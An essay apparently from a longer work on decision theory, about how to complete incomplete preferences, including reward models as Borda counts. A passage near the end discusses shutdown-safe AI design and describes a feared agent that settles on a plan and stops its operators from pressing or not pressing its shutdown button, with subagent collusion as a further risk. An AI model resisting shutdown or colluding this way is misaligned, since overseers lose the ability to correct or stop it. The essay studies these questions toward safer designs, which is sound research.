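Bostrom (2009) proposed a looser model, the moral parliament, which he called a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest a specific voting rule. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group has something to trade. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the imaginary delegates do not.

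Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that forbids pork. If she follows her most credible theory, she has the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she has the clams, which theories with a combined credence of 50% allow. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is plausible, but it depends on how strongly the delegates feel about each dish, and Kira's credences don't determine that.

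In the four-job example, each utility gets 50 delegates. If they make no deal, they expect an even lottery between P and Q, with expected scores of 6.5 and 5 on the two utilities. R scores lower on both, so no delegate has a reason to compromise on it, and the vote is tied. A fifth job scoring 7 and 6 would win every delegate's vote. The parliament can therefore find a good compromise where one exists, but with equal numbers of delegates it doesn't decide between P and Q.

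Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that some versions of the parliament can select compromises that no weighted sum would. They imagine two options, each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, and think that a compromise between them would be better even if it lay below the straight line connecting them. But every option below that line is worse on both theories than some lottery over the two extremes. Under their voting rule, delegates who care about expected scores would never all prefer such an option to the lottery they expect without a deal. To select it, the parliament would need risk-averse delegates or a rule that excludes lotteries.

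Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a market. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the disagreement point is the result of each theory spending its own share. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is gravely wrong. Separately, the theories would spend half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the proportions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, their values for the two theories are

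10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Each theory gets 0 at the disagreement point and 3 under the Nash solution, which is to spend everything on nets. If no option is better for both theories than the disagreement point, Jane divides her money in proportion to her credences, as many donors already do.

This disagreement point has a clearer rationale than the worst available scores, at least for money. For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket instead, so the job-seeker again faces an even chance of P and Q. They consider either drawing the lottery or taking the option most likely to win. They disagree among themselves about how acceptable it is to draw lots in such cases, and the second method gives the job-seeker a tie because P and Q are equally likely to win.

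### Separate and joint decisions

Bargaining can give different answers depending on whether we treat several choices as one problem or separately. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. On each theory, one choice matters a great deal and the other only slightly.

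| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny makes the choices separately, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she makes them together, she can trade one choice against the other, and the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. A weighted sum recommends the same choices whether she makes them separately or together, if its units are fixed and both theories value the choices independently.

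Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem. The only grouping that is not arbitrary would cover every choice in a person's life, and nobody could use it. Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament faces the same dilemma. Narrow decisions can add up to a sequence that is worse, according to every theory, than another available one, but one decision covering everything gives little practical guidance.

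In reply, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together. This is a sensible answer to her case, but it makes the completion of a person's preferences depend partly on how far ahead they can plan. A job-seeker who already knows which flats are available might rank jobs differently from one who has the same preferences but will look for a flat next month.

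In their 2019 preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value across moral theories. They thought the best argument against this conclusion was that bargaining is less prone to let an improbable theory dominate because of its enormous stakes, though this can still happen with some disagreement points. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the bargaining approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

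### Voting on the rankings alone

Someone who distrusts the scores can use only the rankings. The first utility ranks the jobs P, P-minus, R, Q, and the second ranks them Q, R, P, P-minus. Majority rule leaves all five unranked pairs tied, because the two rankings disagree about each one. A third ranking would decide all five by itself.

Other sets of three rankings can produce majority cycles. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, in which a person has equal credence in three theories that rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

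Kenneth May tested in 1954 whether people's choices follow this pattern. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beats one of the others on two of the three criteria, so counting criteria produces a cycle. Seventeen students (27%) chose in that cycle, compared with about eight expected if all the students had chosen at random. The result suggests that some people compare options by counting criteria, although most of the students did not produce the cycle. The preferences of the 17 students have no completion because the cycle is strict.

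Arrow's theorem (1951) shows that the difficulty extends well beyond majority rule. Applied to one person, it concerns rules that combine any set of rankings, one for each admissible utility, into a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose such a rule preserves unanimous strict preferences and ranks each pair of options using only how the utilities rank that pair. If there are at least three options, one utility must be a dictator, meaning that the final ranking always follows its strict preferences.

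The job example shows how one utility becomes a dictator. Suppose the rule ranks P above Q because the first utility does, although the second ranks Q above P. Now add a worse version of Q that both utilities rank below Q. By transitivity, the rule must rank P above this worse version too. But the second utility could rank this new pair either way, and the rule's ranking of a pair may depend only on how the utilities rank that pair. The first utility therefore determines the ranking of the new pair by itself, and similar steps extend its control to every pair. Tying P and Q does not prevent a dictator. Since the rule ranks P above P-minus, it would have to rank Q above P-minus as well, although only the second utility does. The same steps would then give the second utility control of every pair, including P and Q, which would break the tie.

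The theorem gives one person a good reason not to use rankings alone if they have better information. The job-seeker's preferences over lotteries show that, on the first utility, the difference between P and Q is seven times the difference between P and P-minus, and a ranking discards this information. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise think voting is unsuitable for moral theories that measure how much better one option is than another.

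For theories that only rank options, Kaczmarek and colleagues note that William MacAskill has proposed the Borda count, which avoids a dictator by letting other options affect how any two compare. An option gets one point from each ranking for every option below it.

| Job | Points from first utility | Points from second utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |
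| P-minus | 2 | 0 | 2 |

P comes first only because P-minus is on the list; without it, P, Q and R tie with two points each. If Q's employer adds two worse versions of Q that the second utility still ranks above R, Q overtakes P by seven points to six. If the rankings belong to two partners, the second partner can force a four-way tie by falsely claiming to prefer P-minus to P.

### Reward models as Borda counts

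Borda counts also arise where nobody has chosen to hold a vote. Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such a model as compressing many-dimensional preferences into a single number. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

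e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score.

But people may judge by different criteria, and the reward model is not given the criterion behind each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores then rank the options by Borda count, meaning the average probability that each option beats another. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can assign any score to any option. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate matches its observed one, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the scores and the observed win rates give the same order.

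Suppose half the comparisons of the four jobs follow the first utility and half follow the second. P beats P-minus every time and beats Q and R half the time, so its average win rate is 2/3. The average is 1/2 for Q and R and 1/3 for P-minus. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for P, 0 for Q and R, and −0.53 for P-minus. The model therefore predicts that people prefer P to Q 63% of the time and P to P-minus 74% of the time, while the actual rates in the data are 50% and 100%.

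Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where this would matter. Most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Mentioning the grant has the higher expected utility but the lower Borda count, so the reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out. Expected utility and Borda count give the same ranking if the hidden variation affects all options in the same way. In general, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot identify the expected-utility ranking, because comparisons do not show how much each person cares.

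They also trained reward models on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and measured how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Data and method | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
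| Harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low estimate from a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row estimates a distribution of scores for each response and uses a value near the bottom. It roughly halves the rate of harmful preferences but slightly reduces accuracy. The test covered only reward models, so it does not show how chatbots trained with them would behave.

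*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity back to Ernst Zermelo and defines the Borda score relative to the distribution of responses that developers use to generate comparisons, so the result depends on that distribution. For the four jobs, P's lead over Q equals half of P-minus's share of the distribution. If worse versions of Q appeared more often than P-minus, Q would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known faults that reward models inherit from Borda. Another fault it lists is that Borda sometimes rejects an option that beats each of the others by majority.

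Direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this method still relies on implicit reward differences and provides no theory of whose preferences count.

Reweighting the comparisons can correct some of the faults. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a suitable reweighting makes the fitted ranking respect unanimous preferences, and majority preferences when these form a consistent ranking. That would help where most people agree on each pair, but it would not decide between P and Q, because the two utilities split the vote evenly.

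*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects to always choosing the response with the highest Borda score when majorities cycle, because a single choice hides the lack of consensus. It proposes making each group's influence proportional to its size. A chatbot that answers many people can do this by varying its responses, but the job-seeker can take only one job, so a proportional rule would again give them a lottery between P and Q.

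## Completing by default: caution, the status quo and past choices

Majority rule and proportional voting both leave P and Q tied for the job-seeker. People in this position often fall back on a default. They choose the safer option, keep what they already have, or stay consistent with their past choices. A default settles the choice without any claim that one job is better, so it seems to need less justification than a set of weights. But it can still leave people worse off by their own settled preferences.

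### Caution about uncertain outcomes

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a person with two preference relations. The objective relation ranks option f at least as high as option g when the person can convince others that choosing f is right. Others cannot convince the person that the preferences in the subjective relation are wrong. The paper compares the objective relation to a list of proven statements and the subjective relation to a consistent set of statements. The objective relation is usually incomplete because many pairs of options have no proof either way. The subjective relation is complete because the person eventually has to choose.

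In this model, the person has definite tastes but indefinite beliefs. There is a single utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. An act is an option whose outcome may depend on the state, and a constant act has the same outcome in every state. Two axioms connect the relations:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.
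- Caution: if g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Theorem 3 in the paper adds some standard conditions on each relation, such as transitivity and continuity. Together these axioms hold exactly when the same u and C represent both relations:

- f is objectively at least as good as g if and only if its expected utility is at least as high for every p in C;
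- f is subjectively at least as good as g if and only if its lowest expected utility over C is at least as high.

The objective relation is a unanimity ordering, with probability distributions in place of utilities. The subjective relation follows the maxmin rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility.

The job table can also illustrate the theorem if its columns are taken to give the same person's utility in two states, such as a planned reorganisation going ahead or not, and the person has no idea how likely each state is. R then scores 4 in both states, so it is a constant act. Each of the other jobs might score less than 4, so none is objectively at least as good as R. Under Caution, R must therefore rank at least as high as all of them.

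Under a slightly stronger axiom, Default to Certainty, the person strictly prefers the constant act in such cases, and the rest of the ranking follows quickly. Q, which scores 3 or 8, can be compared with a job that scores x in both states. If x is more than 3, Q is not objectively at least as good, so the person prefers the certain x. If x is less than 3, Q is objectively better, so by Consistency the person ranks it at least as high. By continuity, Q is exactly as good as a certain 3, its worst score. In the same way, P is worth 2 and P-minus is worth 1, so the ranking is R, Q, P, P-minus.

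This subjective relation violates independence, and Gilboa and colleagues argue that this is acceptable. In their example, one act pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, or (1, 0), and another pays (0, 1). Someone who knows nothing about the states might call the acts equally good. Mixing (1, 0) half and half with itself changes nothing, but mixing (0, 1) half and half with (1, 0) gives (½, ½), which removes all the uncertainty. The person can prefer this second mixture without embarrassment, although independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good. For the subjective relation, Gilboa and colleagues therefore require independence only when the act mixed into both options is constant, because a constant act cannot hedge one option more than another. They keep full independence for the objective relation, because anyone who can prove that f is at least as good as g can extend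 the proof to their mixtures by adding the usual argument for independence.

Hedging makes the cautious job-seeker's choices unstable. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected score of 6.5 in one state and 5 in the other, so its worst score is higher than R's, which is 4. But once the coin lands, they have either P, with a worst score of 2, or Q, with a worst score of 3, and would rather have R. If they apply the rule again at each choice, they will pay a small fee to swap R for the coin toss, then another to get R back.

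New information can cause similar reversals. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, extend the model to a person who learns something about the state and updates every distribution in C. They expect the objective relation to stay consistent with earlier plans, but not the subjective relation, which the person uses only when forced to choose. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet on red or yellow might have only a 1/3 chance, so the cautious person bets on black or yellow. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, they want to switch, because their bet might now have no chance of winning, while the other still has at least a 1/3 chance.

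Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is extreme, and that critics have often called it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst expected utility. Without Caution, Consistency still limits the subjective relation to distributions in C, but the relation may use only some of them. If the job-seeker considered only probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first state, the worst expected scores would be 4.5 for Q, 4.4 for P, 4 for R and 3.4 for P-minus, so R would fall from first to third. If the subjective relation must also satisfy independence, only one distribution is left, and the ranking is again based on a weighted sum.

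Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that picking one distribution from C may seem arbitrary, but C also involves judgement. They compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level for a statistical test.

A person might try to avoid committing to one rule by combining several. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, studies someone who considers several ways to complete the ordering. If the final choice respects every comparison on which these methods agree, under some technical conditions it maximises a weighted sum of the values they assign. The person still has to choose weights, but now for the methods. Girlanda also finds that pessimism about the methods leads to maxmin over the whole of C only if the person is willing to rely entirely on a method that already satisfies Caution.

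Maxmin is also not quite a completion as defined for the four jobs, because Consistency requires it to preserve only weak comparisons. If R's employer offered a better version of the job, scoring 5 and 4, the unanimity ordering would rank it above R, but maxmin would tie the two because both have a worst score of 4. Breaking such ties by the higher score would restore the strict preference, but the ranking would no longer be continuous.

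### Caution about tastes

In the original example, the columns are two ways of valuing the jobs, and their units are arbitrary. Raw worst scores again give the ranking R, Q, P, P-minus. But if we double the second column, which changes no preference, P and R tie for first with worst scores of 4, followed by Q with 3 and P-minus with 2. R looked like a certain 4 only because of the units chosen for the two utilities. This problem does not arise with uncertain beliefs, because a single utility function supplies every score.

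Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, solve the problem for lotteries over money. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the amount of money that is exactly as good as the lottery. For a lottery p and a utility function v, it is

c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p(v)),

where E_p(v) is the expected utility of p. The rule gives each lottery the lowest certainty equivalent that any admissible utility assigns to it. Doubling a utility doubles the expected utility of the lottery, but it also doubles the utility of every sum of money, so the certainty equivalent stays the same. Adding a constant makes no difference either.

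In one of their examples, a person thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500, and says they would pay at most $3,500 for it. A certain $3,500 is worth $3,500 under every utility function, so caution never lowers its value. Fabio Maccheroni's earlier rule, which uses the lowest raw expected utility, lacks this property.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a completion cautious if it ranks a certain sum above a lottery unless the original ordering ranks the lottery at least as high. They prove that if the original ordering is continuous, satisfies independence and ranks more money above less, it has exactly one cautious completion, which ranks each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent. Caution therefore determines the whole ranking, but the theorem does not show that people ought to be cautious. Always using the highest certainty equivalent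 would give an equally definite ranking.

The rule does fit a well-known pattern in real choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 subjects a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and 80% took the certain sum. The subjects also chose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Each chance of winning in the second problem is a quarter of what it was in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But more than half of the subjects chose the certain $3,000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

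Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with only two utilities, −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% chance of $4,000 is about $2,904, less than $3,000. With the reduced chances, the lowest certainty equivalents are about $535 for the $4,000 prize and $530 for the $3,000 prize, so the preference reverses.

For the four jobs, salary could supply the common scale. P-minus is P with a lower salary and scores one point less on both utilities. If the difference is $1,000 a year and both utilities are linear in salary, a point on either utility is worth $1,000. Doubling the numbers in the second column would make each point there worth $500, so the dollar values would stay the same.

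Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, extend their model to bundles of money and other goods in this way. They note that using money as the measure is not entirely neutral. Another good could replace it only if the person had no doubt about how that good trades off against money. An evening at home could not be the measure for this job-seeker, who is undecided about that trade-off.

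In the 2024 model, people judge options as changes from a reference point, so even when value is measured in money, the same job can be worth different amounts to people starting from different positions. The table shows the lowest value of each offer, in extra salary, for someone leaving each of two current jobs.

| Offer | Current job scores (0, 0) | Current job scores (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| R | $4,000 | $2,000 |
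| Q | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| P | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| P-minus | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A more interesting current job lowers the value of R and Q, even though the person's two ways of valuing the jobs have not changed. It does not lower the value of P or P-minus, whose worst scores are on the second utility.

### Keeping what one has

If the reference point is what someone already owns, caution makes them reluctant to part with it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of a person who is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. The person will pay at most $1 for the mug, in case it is worth only that, but will not sell it for less than $2, in case it is worth that much. Economists call this gap the endowment effect. Under the same assumptions about salary, the job-seeker would need an extra $7,000 a year to leave P for Q, and an extra $6,000 to leave Q for P.

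The usual explanation of the endowment effect is that people give more weight to losses than to equal gains. If so, people who show the effect should also tend to reject bets with equal chances of winning and losing the same amount. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Chapman and colleagues, who found no correlation between the two tendencies. Many subjects showed an endowment effect without any aversion to such bets.

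Reviews of decades of experiments also find that the effect is weaker for familiar goods, and that information about a good's value can shrink or sometimes eliminate it. We would expect this if the effect came from uncertainty about trade-offs. A 1994 experiment by Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes tested the idea more directly by looking at the range of values people found plausible. Subjects tended to choose selling prices above the middle of their range and buying prices below it. This supports the view that people tend to be cautious, but not the extreme rule that they always use the end of the range.

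A simpler way to favour the status quo uses no prices. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), a person with incomplete beliefs prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution they accept. Bewley adds an inertia assumption, which says that the person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative to it. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them.

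Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree about an investment rarely bet against each other. If each had a single probability for every event, they would usually find a bet that both expected to win. With inertia, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one accepts for it is higher than the highest the other accepts. By contrast, Bewley shows that two people who follow the maxmin rule and choose different investments from the same set would be willing to make side bets afterwards.

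Inertia applies to tastes in the same way, with admissible utilities in place of probability distributions. A job-seeker who holds P, Q or R keeps it whichever other jobs become available, and one who holds P-minus moves only to P. If all four jobs are better than the current one on both utilities, the rule allows a move to P, Q or R but does not determine which. If unexpected offers arrive one at a time, the first acceptable offer becomes the new status quo, so the order of the offers can determine which job the job-seeker ends up with.

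Inertia is therefore a rule for choosing, not a completion. The person keeps P when offered Q and keeps Q when offered P, and no strict ranking of the two jobs could explain both choices. A tie would not explain them either, because a person who holds Q also refuses a better-paid version of P.

Bewley says plainly that inertia does not follow from rationality, and argues only that it is consistent with it. He gives three versions:

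- The person makes a plan and changes it only when a completely unexpected option arises that improves on it.
- The person expects new options to arise but plans to use them only where refusing them would be worse by every distribution. Bewley proves that a plan of this kind can be undominated if the new options are suitably independent of the person's other choices.
- The person cannot plan for everything, and keeps to an approximate plan until they find an improvement.

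The third is the most realistic version and the hardest to defend. Bewley illustrates the difficulty with a person who can borrow against a later income of either 3 or 5. The person puts the probability of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3, and spending x in a period gives a utility of log(1 + x). If they ignore the possibility of insurance, borrowing 2 is an undominated plan. An insurer then offers two units in the low-income state for every unit given up in the high-income state. Buying this insurance is not an improvement if the low income has a probability of 1/6, so under inertia the person declines it. But if they had considered the possibility of insurance at the start, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure. Bewley shows that this plan would have been better under every distribution they accept, however unlikely they thought the offer.

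He falls back on arguing that nobody can foresee everything and that inertia makes life simpler. That is a fair reason not to reconsider one's job every week, but it hardly applies to someone with several offers and a month to think.

Inertia is also hard to observe directly. Bewley suggests showing subjects a photograph of someone whose true age can be verified, then offering a series of lotteries that depend on that age, each as a replacement for the last one accepted. He expects the subjects to behave much as maxmin predicts, because they know that more offers are coming and will not treat the latest lottery as a fixed status quo. As an alternative, he proposes comparing people who already have different stakes in an event such as losing a job, to see whether those who would suffer from it will pay as much for insurance as others would demand to provide it. Bewley cites earlier work by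 Einhorn and Hogarth, which found that buying prices for insurance tend to be lower than selling prices when the probability of the event is vague.

### Losing through a series of swaps

Inertia prevents a type of loss that worries many decision theorists. In Broome's puzzle about successive choices, the job-seeker gives up P for Q and then Q for P-minus. If P's employer then lets them return to P for a small fee, the process can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone where they began but with less money. Inertia stops it at the first trade, because Q is not better than P on both utilities.

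Inertia has the opposite fault if the jobs come in a different order. Suppose the person holds P-minus and can exchange it for Q, and only then exchange Q for P. Under inertia, the person refuses Q and so never gets the chance to take P, although P is better than P-minus on both utilities.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed the rule of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. A person who has given up P for Q must refuse P-minus, but someone who has never turned down P may choose either Q or P-minus. Two people with the same preferences may therefore choose differently from the same pair because of what each has previously rejected. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, because refusing P-minus would be absurd if the offer of Q fell through and only P-minus was left.

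Considering past choices does not always prevent a loss. The person who starts with P-minus and refuses Q has not yet turned down P, so Thornley's rule allows the refusal. Avoiding this loss requires looking ahead. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, has the agent choose between whole plans and reject any plan that is worse than another available one. The results for the two series of swaps are as follows.

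| Rule | Start with P, then offers of Q and P-minus | Start with P-minus, then offers of Q and P |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap unless the new job is worse | P-minus | P |
| Keep the current job unless the new one is better | P | P-minus |
| Never take anything worse than a job already turned down | P or Q | P, Q or P-minus |
| Choose a plan that no other plan beats | P or Q | P or Q |

Only the last rule avoids P-minus in both cases, but it assumes that the person knows which offers will follow. Thornley's rule is still useful to someone who does not know this.

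Thornley's rule may exclude another option each time the person turns something down. This resembles completing their preferences gradually, but the rule excludes less than a completion would. In the proof of the extension theorem, ranking Q above P also ranked Q above P-minus. Under Thornley's rule, a person who gives up P for Q must refuse to exchange Q for P-minus but may still go back to P.

If the person moves between the jobs until they have turned down each one at least once, Thornley's rule excludes only P-minus. P, Q and R remain open, as in the canonical completion, which ties all the undominated jobs for first place. The two approaches differ when P's employer offers a higher salary. If P and Q were tied, the person would have to prefer the improved P to Q. Under Thornley's rule they can still keep Q, although turning down the improved P means they can't take the original P later.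 The rule removes dominated options one by one without ranking those that remain.

### Would the person gain by deciding in advance?

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are unlikely to last. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each maximising its own utility. If every subagent can veto any change, the committee behaves as inertia requires. But the subagents can do better by agreeing a contract in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell think such contracts will tend to complete the committee's preferences.

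Suppose the person in the four-jobs example holds R and will receive one other offer, which is equally likely to be P or Q. If either utility can veto a switch, the person will keep R and score 4 on both. If the two utilities agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, the expected scores are 6.5 and 5. This contract raises both expected scores and fills two of the gaps by ranking P and Q above R. It does not rank P against Q, because choosing one over the other would raise the score on one utility and lower it on the other.

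Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the post's argument considers only a short-sighted veto rule. He agrees that this rule leads to dominated strategies in cases like the one where inertia keeps P-minus, but he denies that every rule for incomplete preferences does. Petersen also claims that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, and offers theorems to show it.

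That answers the objection that such an agent must lose out, but an agent that avoids dominated plans may still have to act as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the job-seeker will face one of two equally likely choices, either between P and Q or between P-minus and Q, and must plan for both.

| Choice between P and Q | Choice between P-minus and Q | Expected first score | Expected second score |
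|---|---|---|---|
| P | P-minus | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| P | Q | 6.5 | 5 |
| Q | Q | 3 | 8 |
| Q | P-minus | 6 | 4.5 |

The plan in the last row is worse on both utilities than the plan to take P in one case and Q in the other. Thornley's rule would not exclude it, because only one of the two choices will arise and the person will never turn down P before being offered P-minus. Someone who compares whole plans will see that it is worse. Each of the other three plans maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities for one range of weights on the first utility: above 7/13, between 6/13 and 7/13, or below 6/13.

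This holds for any finite planning problem in which the person may also randomise between plans. By the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, if no other plan beats a plan on every admissible utility, that plan maximises some weighted sum of those utilities. A person who carries it out therefore makes the same choices as someone who had completed their preferences with those weights.

Wentworth makes a similar point in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He is concerned about trammelling, in which an agent gradually loses the freedom to choose between incomparable options as it makes more choices. He thinks that for Petersen's agent, all the trammelling happens at the start, when it picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

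Petersen replies that choosing an option does not show that the agent prefers it. Suppose an agent can choose between A, B and A+, which is a better version of A, and it cannot compare B with either of the others. It may pick B today, but might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again. Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that the set of options the agent was willing to choose at the outset shrinks, and here that set has not changed. He argues that it does not shrink under certainty or ordinary uncertainty, and shrinks only to a limited extent when the agent is unaware of some future options.

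I think both are right about different things, and the job-seeker needs Wentworth's point more. The preferences do not change, since nothing in them required one of the three undominated plans over the others. But a plan settles the job-seeker's choices as definitely as a completion would, and they have to pick one of the three without guidance from their settled preferences. A single plan also leaves little freedom to take P on some days and Q on others. Both choices are optimal only at a weight of exactly 6/13, and at that weight the job-seeker must always choose Q over P-minus.

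The disagreement matters to Wentworth and Petersen because it bears on how to design an AI agent that people can safely shut down. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between courses of events in which it is shut down at different times, so that it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Such an agent would have to keep its preferences incomplete. Wentworth fears that it would settle on a plan in which the button is pressed, or one in which it is not, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen agrees that being willing to choose either outcome does not make an agent safe to shut down, and he relies on further requirements in Thornley's proposal. He also thinks that collusion would be the main obstacle if someone built the agent out of subagents.

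A plan fills gaps only for the situations it covers. A job-seeker who plans for this month's four offers can still be undecided about a job in another country that nobody has mentioned. Planning for more possibilities leaves fewer gaps, and ignoring them risks losses like the one in Bewley's insurance example.

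## Filling gaps with what a person would value under better conditions

A plan settles what the job-seeker will do, but not which job would suit them better. They might expect that they would know if they had tried both P and Q, or had more time to think. Idealised extrapolation uses this idea to fill the gaps with what the person would prefer under better conditions.

The argument for it has three premises:

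1. The person's preferences have gaps because the person knows too little or has not reflected enough.
2. An improved version of the person, without these limitations, would have no gaps.
3. The improved version's ranking has authority for the actual person.

If all three are true, we can complete the ordering by adopting the improved version's ranking, and nobody has to pick weights, a disagreement point or a default.

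The idea is attractive in cases where someone has made a simple mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. Someone who knows that it is in box B does not help Fred by handing him box A. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives a case closer to a gap in preferences. A person who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, but would love it if they tried it. Their lack of desire does not show that pineapple would do them no good. Similarly, a job-seeker who has never worked long hours may be undecided about P only because they don't know what its hours would be like.

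### Ideal observers and informed advisers

Sobel traces this family of theories to John Stuart Mill, who held that the best judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick later based a person's good on what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. Twentieth-century philosophers developed several versions, which differ over who judges and what the better conditions are.

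Roderick Firth's 1952 version concerns moral judgements. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake and no distorting passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise an ordinary human being. An act is right if every such observer would approve of it, so an act on which two of them disagreed would not count as right under Firth's definition. The theory suits public questions better than the choice of a job, since an observer without particular interests has no preference between absorbing work and free evenings.

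In Richard Brandt's version (1979), the actual person is still the judge. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without pressure from other people's values. A job-seeker who wants absorbing work only because a parent admired it might lose the desire this way. But the procedure tests desires one at a time. If the desires for interesting work and for time at home both survive, the person may still be unable to rank P against Q.

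Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them, acting as an adviser, would want their actual self to want. This may differ from what the adviser would want for themselves. In one of his examples, a traveller who feels ill craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. His informed self would want him to have clear fluids, which he could digest more easily. Similarly, an adviser with great stamina might enjoy P but tell the job-seeker, who tires easily, to take Q.

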